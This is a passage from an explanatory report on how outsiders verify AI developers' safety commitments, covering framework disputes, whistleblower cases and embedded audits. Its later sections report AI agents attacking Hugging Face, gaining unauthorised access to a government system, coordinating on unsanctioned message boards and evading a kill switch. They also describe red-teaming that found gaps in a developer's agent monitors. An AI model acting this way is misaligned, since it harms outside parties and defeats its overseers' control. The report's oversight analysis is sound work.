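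In the same part of the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions. OpenAI therefore knew about the other reading by the time it published the card. The Midas Project argued that if the rules really were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

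#### Which reading fits the text better

OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it makes sense to match each safeguard to a risk in the column beside it. The only risk in that column that comes from the model itself, rather than from people misusing it, depends on long-range autonomy. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any area.

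But the safeguards column already contains a condition, large-scale internal deployment, and whoever wrote it could have added autonomy there. OpenAI would find it harder to explain the framework's list of claims that the company might make to show that it is safe from a misaligned model. One of those claims is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that a lack of autonomy was meant to be a way of satisfying the requirement, backed by evidence from OpenAI, rather than a reason to skip it.

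An outside reader had also understood the rule roughly as the Midas Project did, long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, summarised High cybersecurity capability as triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, qualified with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the AI safety advocacy group Encode, was more certain in February 2026, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

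The Midas Project has the more natural reading, but OpenAI's is possible. The fairest classification is an ambiguity that leans towards a breach.

#### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI's reading helps the company only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown it on proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy.

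The card's other results are mixed. In simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the attack scenarios, against 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. But when Irregular, an outside security lab, tested it on multi-stage attacks that required planning and recovery from errors, it completed none. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

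None of these results shows whether the model could have carried out a serious attack with nobody directing it. Under the Midas Project's reading, an outsider needs to know the model's cybersecurity rating, which OpenAI publishes, and roughly how widely OpenAI's staff use the model. Under OpenAI's reading, the outsider also needs to know about a capability that the company says it can't yet measure well.

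#### What happened afterwards

California's attorney general could investigate, but the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. It would presumably give the same answer whether or not it was investigating, so the reply isn't evidence for or against the allegation. No official finding seems to have become public since.

OpenAI's clarification also took time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, still discussed changing the framework in the future. Two weeks later, its *Path to Astra* applied the framework to a new model, Astra, and linked to the April 2025 announcement, which suggests that OpenAI had not yet replaced the disputed wording.

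By then the same watchdogs had also compared a July 2026 incident with OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), Calvin and the head of the Midas Project both thought the model involved seemed to have reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards.

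This argument relied less on the wording of the safeguard than on what the model could do, which outsiders were inferring from one incident. Calvin carried out the fifth step of the method in public by asking OpenAI questions, including whether it disputed the Critical designation. OpenAI made its first Critical designation on 1 September, for Astra. It had described the evidence about Astra as separate from the Hugging Face incident.

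### When the company changes the rule

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026, according to Anthropic's page about the policy. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called the change a "walk-back on pause commitments" and urged Anthropic to reverse it.

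Suppose Anthropic had kept developing a model without adequate safeguards while a competitor was close behind. This would have broken its pledge in January 2026 but not in March, because the pledge had changed by then. A critic in March could still argue that Anthropic was failing to take reasonable care, or that it should never have changed the policy. Those are serious concerns, but the critic would have to defend them on their merits, since quoting the old pledge would no longer prove a breach.

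The new condition is also harder to check because whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends partly on models that it and its competitors haven't released. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives outsiders more to look for. Under it, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must publicly acknowledge the change. An outsider who found that OpenAI had lowered its safeguards for this reason without acknowledging it would have found a breach.

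*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that if several companies measure their risks against those of their competitors, they could all lower their standards together. It also argues that when a company doesn't log its changes, outsiders can't easily tell sensible revisions from weaker promises. OpenAI included a change log in the 2025 version of its framework, and recorded there that it would now handle persuasion risks outside the framework. Anyone who complained in 2026 that OpenAI had broken the framework by not testing a model for persuasion would have cited a rule that no longer applied.

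Saved copies with dates can also help show when a company changed a promise. If a company weakens a promise shortly before a launch that would have broken it, the change may be within its rights, but the timing is worth asking about.

### Scoring many companies at once

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute concerned one safeguard at one company. Researchers have also tried to compare companies across the industry by scoring either their promises or the evidence that they have kept them.

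*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scores the promises in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will".

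Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept their commitments to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to relevant staff. They then searched what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool whose links they checked by hand.

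| | Study of frameworks | Study of White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | The text of safety frameworks | Companies' published evidence of what they have done |
| Companies | 12 | 16 |
| Highest score | Anthropic, 34% | OpenAI, 83% |
| Lowest score | Cohere, 8% | Apple, 13% |
| Typical score | Median of 18% | Average of 53% |
| Meaning of a zero | The framework does not mention the practice | The researchers found no sufficient evidence |

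OpenAI scored 33% in the study of frameworks, close behind Anthropic, and 83% in the study of commitments. The two scores are consistent, because a company can publish plenty of evidence that it kept fairly undemanding promises and still have a framework that falls far short of practice in the nuclear industry.

#### What the framework scores measure

The framework scores measure what companies wrote, not whether they followed it. A company could score well and ignore its framework, or have strict internal practices that it never wrote down. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge both possibilities and conclude that outsiders cannot tell them apart without independent auditing.

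The researchers also judged the frameworks against a standard that no company yet meets. A company that adopted the best practice of any of the 12 companies on each criterion would still score only 54%. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

The rankings depend heavily on what the scorer counts. Meta scored 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers other evidence about a company's safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Small differences in these scores deserve little weight.

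Someone checking a concern can also use the study to see how often a comparison is likely to have an ambiguous result. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition, which would make it very hard to show from public documents that a company had broken a promise to avoid "severe" risk. Many also used phrases like "as appropriate" that left them discretion over important decisions such as pausing development.

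This gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a breach because OpenAI had written down a specific safeguard and the capability level that triggers it. A company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse, even if its practices were no safer. Laws that penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks could strengthen this incentive unless they also require the frameworks to be specific.

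#### What the commitment scores measure

Wang and colleagues come closer to asking whether companies did what they promised, but a low score doesn't prove a breach. Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything, so a company could have excellent security and keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. The commitment to protect model weights also suited some of the companies badly because they mostly don't develop models. Under the classification above, most of these zeros mean "no evidence".

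High scores should also be read with care, because the researchers accepted only information that the companies had published. They left out leaks, news reports and outside analyses, partly so that each company would control its own score. This is a fair way to compare companies, but it means that a company gets credit for describing a practice and keeps that credit even if a journalist later reports that the company abandoned it.

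Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence of having kept them. Companies could then publish a report, for example after six months, on what they had done for each one. With that report, a checker could complete the third step of the method without guessing which document should exist. A company that promised such a report and didn't publish it would also clearly have broken its commitment.

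### When a published statement is false

Anyone can repeat a comparison of public documents. A reader can check the Midas Project's allegation by reading OpenAI's framework and the system card, without having to trust the Midas Project or ask an employee to risk their job. A reader who disagrees can point to the sentence they think the group misread.

The method works much less well if the company's account is wrong. In the case of the skipped test, someone recorded the test as done. If the company copied that record into its system card, an outsider would find the required test in the required document and conclude that the company had kept its promise. A very attentive reader might notice that the score was identical to the previous model's, but that could have an innocent explanation.

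Public statements can also be true but omit important facts. In a February 2026 system card, OpenAI wrote that it monitored all internal use of its Codex coding tools that went through its standard software. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of its models that involved tools. Both statements can be true because they cover different activities. But readers of the system card could not have used it to confirm that the monitoring OpenAI described was working, or to learn which runs had no monitoring, though some of the staff who ran those jobs presumably knew.

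## Documents and testimony from insiders

When a company's published account is wrong, someone inside usually knows. That person may have a document, such as a log that lists a skipped test as done, or may only be able to describe what happened. Journalists and courts have long tested both kinds of evidence, and most of their methods work for AI companies with little change.

### How journalists and courts test insider evidence

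Authenticating a document means establishing that it is what the person presenting it claims. A journalist who receives a leaked memo might compare its layout and file data with genuine memos, check that the people it names held their stated jobs on the memo's date, and ask a second employee to describe the memo before showing them the copy. In a US federal court, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a jury to find the document genuine. Testimony from someone who saw the author write it can be enough. For a computer file, an expert can show that a copy matches the original by comparing their hashes, which are short strings of characters that change if anyone alters the file.

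A genuine document can still be false. In the skipped-test case, someone at the company really made the log entry, but the test never ran. Courts guard against this with the hearsay rule, which generally stops people from using an out-of-court statement to prove that it is true. Courts do admit routine business records unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy, so the employee's lawyer would use the computing data to challenge the log. They also let someone suing a company use its employees' statements about their own work, so the engineer's message that nobody had run the test could probably count against the company.

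Asking the company is often the quickest way to authenticate a document. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Meta's legal team, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the document.

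Asking for comment also reveals to the company what the journalist has. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. A careful journalist may therefore describe a document to the company rather than send the file, because the file could contain marks that identify the copy.

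When no document records an event, journalists look for a second source with direct knowledge, such as someone who attended the meeting or ran the test. Several people who all heard the story from one colleague add little confirmation, as the compliance officer's calculation showed. Similarly, ordinary witnesses in US courts may testify only about matters they know personally.

Courts and some legislatures can also put witnesses under oath. Lying then becomes a crime, which makes a sworn answer about a dated event more credible. An oath doesn't help if the witness doesn't know the answer. The New York City Council announced that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would testify under oath at its hearing on AI risks on 5 October 2026. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Asked about the three safety researchers the company had just dismissed, she said she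 had not been involved in the decision and didn't know whether they had lost their jobs for sharing information, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. The council would have had to question the person who made the decision to find out.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong that he had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement and had given up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing staff had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the exit agreement existed, and that they risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused.

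Altman replied the next day that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, Vox then obtained company documents that contradicted him. They included the incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity. Altman had signed these papers in April 2023, and they gave that company wide powers to take the equity back.

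Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to read the clause and took formal responsibility for it. He may not have read it, since chief executives sign long documents that their lawyers prepare. The documents therefore showed what OpenAI could do to its former staff, but left some doubt about what Altman knew.

OpenAI also told former staff that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". This may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because a threat to take someone's equity can keep them quiet even if the company never carries it out. The manager's threat in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model works the same way. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders also had little reason before May 2024 to be reassured by former employees' silence.

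OpenAI promised to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreements and to release former staff from it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements and said it would not enforce the existing ones. It is less clear how many people OpenAI released. AIWI counts five who have publicly said they were released, while a LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. People have no particular reason to announce their release, so the small number of announcements is only weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

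It is also unclear when the practice began. AIWI traces it to 2017, while *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces it back to at least 2019. Both could be right, and a signed agreement from 2017 would settle the question. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the agreements broke federal whistleblower law. The regulator has not disclosed whether it acted.

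### Dismissals with two explanations

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a team that studied how to control future AI systems, in April 2024. That June he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo calling the company's security badly inadequate against theft by foreign states, and that he had shared it with some board members after a serious security incident. He said OpenAI gave him a warning over the memo and later told him it was a major reason for his dismissal. By his account, OpenAI also accused him of leaking because he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had removed the sensitive parts first.

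Two people told the *New York Times* that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. OpenAI told the newspaper in July 2024 that it had dealt with the incident and informed its board before Aschenbrenner joined. It disagreed with his description of its security and said that his security concerns had not led to his departure. Sources other than Aschenbrenner therefore support the incident, and OpenAI accepts that he raised concerns. The only evidence about why he was dismissed is still his account and the company's, which conflict.

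If OpenAI began investigating the planning document only after the memo reached the board, that would support Aschenbrenner. The leak would also look more like a pretext if colleagues who had shared similar documents with outsiders got a mild warning or nothing at all. Neither the dates nor OpenAI's treatment of those colleagues is public. No known change in OpenAI's security can be traced to the memo.

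OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers in autumn 2026 led to a similar dispute. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, first identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI did not confirm the names, but the three went public themselves on 8 October.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for it. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

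OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* adds that the company described a pattern of misconduct in handling research information.

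The three researchers addressed some of this in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives, and had not been the source of a press article about OpenAI's newer model designs. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also volunteered that Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive about it. The admission makes them somewhat more credible, although they may have expected OpenAI to bring it up.

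Much of this can be checked. The board members could say whether they knew about the contacts, and METR could say what it received, as far as its confidentiality agreements allow.

Public criticism alone does not explain why OpenAI chose these three, who also stood out for their close work with outside investigators. On 11 September Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Wang had signed a petition for the US government to pace AI development, along with, by her count, 1,385 others whom she took to be staff of frontier developers. Working with investigators would have given the three more opportunities to mishandle information, and would also have made them more troublesome to a company that wanted to keep problems private.

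### The week of testing for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests for GPT-4o, which it had launched in May, into one week. The newspaper cited unnamed insiders, one of whom complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

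The most useful source had direct knowledge as a member of the preparedness team, which tests for dangerous capabilities. This person confirmed that the schedule had been squeezed but disputed the most damaging interpretation, saying that a week had been enough to complete the tests. The source also said that OpenAI was rethinking how it did them.

OpenAI's safety framework at the time seems to have set no minimum testing period, so a week of testing would not by itself have violated it. The testing could still have fallen short of reasonable care if the testers had to skip something important. OpenAI published the model's system card in August, almost three months after launch, which was too late for the card alone to settle whether the testing was adequate.

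AIWI lists a separate report from April 2025, in which insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. The report cannot corroborate the claim about GPT-4o because it concerns later models. It does give a reason to worry about short tests, since insiders said testers had once found dangerous capabilities only two months into a six-month period. It also casts some doubt on how much OpenAI's rethinking achieved.

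### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's system cards. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*, arguing that OpenAI moves too fast from one launch to the next and relies too much on releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error.

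Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and a later review found that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government system in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*. These admissions support Robinson's account of the failures and are strong evidence that the two incidents happened.

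The evidence that the company's culture caused these failures is weaker. A more careful developer might also have suffered some of them, because the technology is new. To connect the culture to a failure, a checker would want a decision with a known date, such as a manager going ahead with a training run after an engineer had warned that the controls were weak.

According to Mint's summary, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that employees had raised worries about security and model monitoring with executives before some of the agents escaped. Their messages, if they still exist, would show who knew what and when. But Robinson may have been one of the newspaper's sources, so his essay and its report might not be independent.

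OpenAI told Robinson that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It has done both, but largely after something went wrong or a finished model tested poorly, which is close to the pattern Robinson criticised. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI also pointed to more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. OpenAI had already introduced a new monitoring system after the earlier incidents, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, so that improvement should not be credited to Robinson's essay.

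### Jacob Coxon's testimony

Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He testified at the New York hearing that, on the current path, humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in human extinction.

Company records can't confirm Coxon's estimate of the probability of losing control, and neither can a second witness who agrees with it. A checker can ask Coxon what he means by losing control, by what date he expects it, and what would change his mind. The checker can also separate the facts behind his estimate from the reasoning, and look at how his earlier predictions turned out. An insider knows more than outsiders about what his company has done recently, but may not be much better at predicting what will happen to humanity.

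Insiders' estimates are hard to compare because they can be for different outcomes. Balesni, while still at OpenAI, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. Coxon's figure is for losing control, which might not kill everyone, so the two may disagree less than they seem to. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, also gave warnings at the hearing. But the same arguments may have persuaded all of them, so their agreement adds little evidence.

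Coxon also made the factual claim that AI companies "move fast, break things, fix them later". The claim would become a checkable process concern if he named a launch, a decision and the rule the decision broke.

Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked the company representatives to quantify the worst-case risk. Dwyer replied that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Dwyer's standard was demanding, but OpenAI cannot know whether it meets that standard without some estimate of the risk. Dwyer also said that developers should not train models unless they can make an extremely strong case that the models will stay under human control. The council could ask to see that case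 for OpenAI's current models.

Even the wording of public testimony needs checking. ABC News quotes Dwyer on the chance that something catastrophic "will go wrong", but Dugan reports the phrase as "will work". BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026) provides a full transcript of the ten-hour hearing and advises readers to check the video before quoting.

Days after Coxon resigned, Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that AI development should slow down. Coxon may have influenced them, but they were also responding to security incidents that summer. The New York City Council is considering several bills, including one that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

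| Claim | Evidence offered | Company's answer | Independent support | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI used equity to silence departing staff (2024) | Kokotajlo's account, then signed documents | An apology; Altman said he had not known | The documents confirm the terms | OpenAI dropped the clause and promised releases |
| OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner largely over a security memo (2024) | His account | His concerns did not lead to his departure | For a security incident, not for the reason | Nothing publicly traceable to the memo |
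| OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week (2024) | Unnamed insiders | It did not cut corners | A member of the testing team confirmed the timetable | OpenAI was reportedly rethinking its tests |
| OpenAI dismissed three researchers over safety concerns (2026) | Their posts and letter | A breach of trust, unrelated to safety concerns | None yet for the reason | Nothing yet |
| OpenAI's culture is too careless for advanced AI (2026) | Robinson's experience and recent incidents | It pauses when it needs to | OpenAI's reports confirm incidents, not their cause | Nothing clearly traceable to the essay |
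| Humanity will probably lose control of AI (2026) | Coxon's judgement | No level of catastrophic risk is acceptable | Others share the worry, but nobody can confirm the estimate | The council is considering bills |

OpenAI changed its exit agreements within days, and this was the only case in which outsiders could read the disputed wording. The change was also easy for OpenAI to make, because it did not have to delay a launch. Good documents might not bring such a quick response if addressing the concern would delay the company by months.

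### AIWI's collection of cases

AIWI looked for patterns across many more cases. It reviewed over 70 and published 22, drawing on news reports, congressional records, company documents and whistleblowers' own accounts. It invited the named whistleblowers to comment, though some did not reply, and it did not contact the companies.

Six of the cases have named whistleblowers. Besides Kokotajlo, they are Frances Haugen (Facebook), Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru (both Google), Lukasz Krupski (Tesla) and Shane Jones (Microsoft). AIWI found that all six tried internal channels before going outside, and that some change at the company followed in every case. Results for the whistleblowers themselves were mixed. Three founded organisations that work on AI accountability. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but is still unemployed.

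The other 16 cases are anonymous reports that reached the press between March 2025 and February 2026. According to AIWI, they show companies cutting back safety teams and trying to deter disclosures, governments adopting AI faster than the companies' internal oversight can keep up, repeated child-safety failures, and public claims that differ from what insiders describe. Six of the 16 cases involve OpenAI and five involve xAI.

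The collection gives insiders a useful idea of what may happen to them, but it cannot show how often internal channels fail. Suppose 100 employees report a concern internally. The company resolves 60 of the concerns, 30 employees give up, and 10 go to the press. A collection based on public sources could include only those 10, so the internal channel would appear to have failed every time, even though it worked in 60 cases.

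A disclosure that changes something is more likely to become well known, and so to be included among six prominent cases. The six anonymous reports about OpenAI could reflect worse conduct, a larger staff or more attention from journalists. A list of the cases AIWI left out, with its reasons, would help readers judge how much its selection produced the patterns.

AIWI also makes some claims more strongly in one place than in another. In its announcement, it says that more than 500 former OpenAI employees were bound by the exit agreements, but on its page about the case it says they "may have signed". It also credits Kokotajlo's case in the announcement with influencing several pieces of legislation, then later concedes that the direct link is unknown. AIWI exists to support whistleblowers, so it has some interest in showing that speaking up works.

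### The companies' objections

A company can often fairly reply that an employee saw only part of what happened. OpenAI made this point about Aschenbrenner when it said it had dealt with the incident before he joined. The objection is stronger against broad claims, such as Robinson's and Coxon's descriptions of the culture of whole companies, because neither can have seen every team. It was weak against the reports on the exit agreements because Vox had the text. Company witnesses can have the same limitation, as Dwyer did when the council asked her about the dismissals.

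Companies may also suggest that the insider has a grievance. Aschenbrenner and the three researchers have a reason to describe their dismissals as punishment for raising concerns, just as OpenAI has a reason to deny it. The objection is weak against Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million to stay free to criticise. Evidence from before the dispute is especially useful. If Aschenbrenner's memo became public, readers could see what he had warned about and when, regardless of how he now feels about OpenAI. The New York bill would also give some whistleblowers a financial motive, which is a good reason to check their documents carefully but not to ignore them.

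Trade secrets are a more serious objection, because a company that has done nothing wrong may still be unable to publish the proof. The objection doesn't apply to the exit agreements, since a company can protect a model's design without keeping those contracts secret. It might apply to the planning document that Aschenbrenner shared, and a neutral reviewer could check by comparing the version he sent with the original.

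The objection is strongest in the case of the three researchers. If they did mishandle research secrets, OpenAI might have to reveal those secrets to prove it in public. Courts' standard solution is to let a judge read the material privately or to restrict it to the lawyers on both sides. OpenAI could show its investigation file to an independent reviewer whom the researchers also accept. Until someone outside the dispute sees that file, the public has no good way to tell which side is right.

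## Audits and on-site assessments

A company can settle some disputes about its safety processes by opening its files to an outsider. In an audit, an independent checker uses non-public information to compare a company's practices with a stated standard. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's, usually while working in its offices. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the evaluation nonprofit METR carried out the first embedded assessment at an AI developer in March 2026, so there is little experience to judge the method by.

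### Checking the skipped test with access

Someone investigating the skipped test with this kind of access would probably start with the company's systems, because their records are harder to change later than people's accounts. She would search the computing records for the test job in the weeks before the launch, open any output files, and look up who marked the test as done and when.

If the evaluator finds no record of the job, the strength of that evidence depends on how well the company keeps track of its computers. METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they do this. Suppose a test that was run leaves a record 99% of the time, and a skipped test never does. A missing record is then 100 times as likely if the team skipped the test. It would raise the probability that the team skipped it from 34%, the compliance officer's estimate after the employee's report, to about 98%.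 If the company loses track of one job in five, a missing record is only 5 times as likely, and the probability rises to about 72%. The evaluator can check how reliable the company's records are by looking up a few tests that everyone agrees took place.

The auditor also needs to talk to the staff, who may have an explanation that isn't in the logs. For example, a partner may have run the test on its own computers, or the team may have reused results from an earlier model. She should ask the engineers separately, then check their explanation against the systems. If a partner ran the test, it should have the output files.

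She can learn from the documents whether what happened was allowed. If the framework let teams reuse results with a manager's written approval, she has to find that approval and check its date. But relying on documents alone would badly mislead her, because the false entry is itself a document and may have been copied into the launch approval, the system card and the board's briefing.

Finding a skipped test is harder for an auditor who has heard no allegation. Suppose a developer launched 12 models in a year and skipped the test for one of them. An auditor who checks three launches at random has a 25% chance of picking that one. If the developer skipped the test for three of the 12, the auditor has about a 62% chance of picking at least one of them. Random checks are therefore better at finding repeated lapses than a single one. If an employee names the launch, the auditor doesn't have to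 search for it and can open records that the employee can't.

### The first assessments

METR reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks at Anthropic red-teaming (attacking to find weaknesses) part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents for harmful behaviour. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses, including gaps in what the monitors covered. METR said one weakness was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which supports the case for having evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic fixed another less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

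In that case, one person examined part of one company's monitoring. METR's published account doesn't mention any test of whether staff reviewed the monitors' alerts quickly enough. For a process concern, this would often matter more than how well the monitors detect problems, because alerts are useless if nobody reads them. METR also didn't describe an agreed procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix something.

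The second assessment, reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August, rather than the two they had planned. OpenAI invited them back twice, to clear up questions about how it had put the data together and to fill gaps they had pointed out.

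The extra visits gave the team much better evidence. At first it had about 285 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were bound to include many agents that took part and couldn't reliably show how many held back. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some the team already had. It selected these with a simple search for agents that had used their main message board for coordination. The team had also mistaken a word that kept appearing in the messages for the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

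The evaluators couldn't rely on records alone, so they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to understand what the data did and didn't contain. Because the transcripts had no times for individual actions, the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Times would matter just as much to someone investigating the skipped test, since a test run the day after the launch would leave much the same files as one run the day before.

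The team faced serious limits, though. It could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team also had to ask for data because it could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly. There was so much data that the team delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which METR says had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites an estimate that around 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts.

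OpenAI also set the period under review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, while METR gives it as 26 June to 13 July. The difference hardly matters, because nearly all the material the team read dated from 7 July or later. More importantly, the scope excluded the unsanctioned message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using in training since May.

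The bigger problem for anyone with a process concern is that the team examined a limited set of questions. It agreed with OpenAI to answer seven, mostly about which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how well the company had investigated, or whether its planned fixes were any good. The report therefore contains very little about the managers, and readers can't use it to confirm or refute David Robinson's claim that OpenAI's culture made such incidents likely.

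OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an outline of the engagement's scope and terms. METR states on the report's first page that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB has the legal power to demand evidence, whereas METR could get access only on terms OpenAI agreed to.

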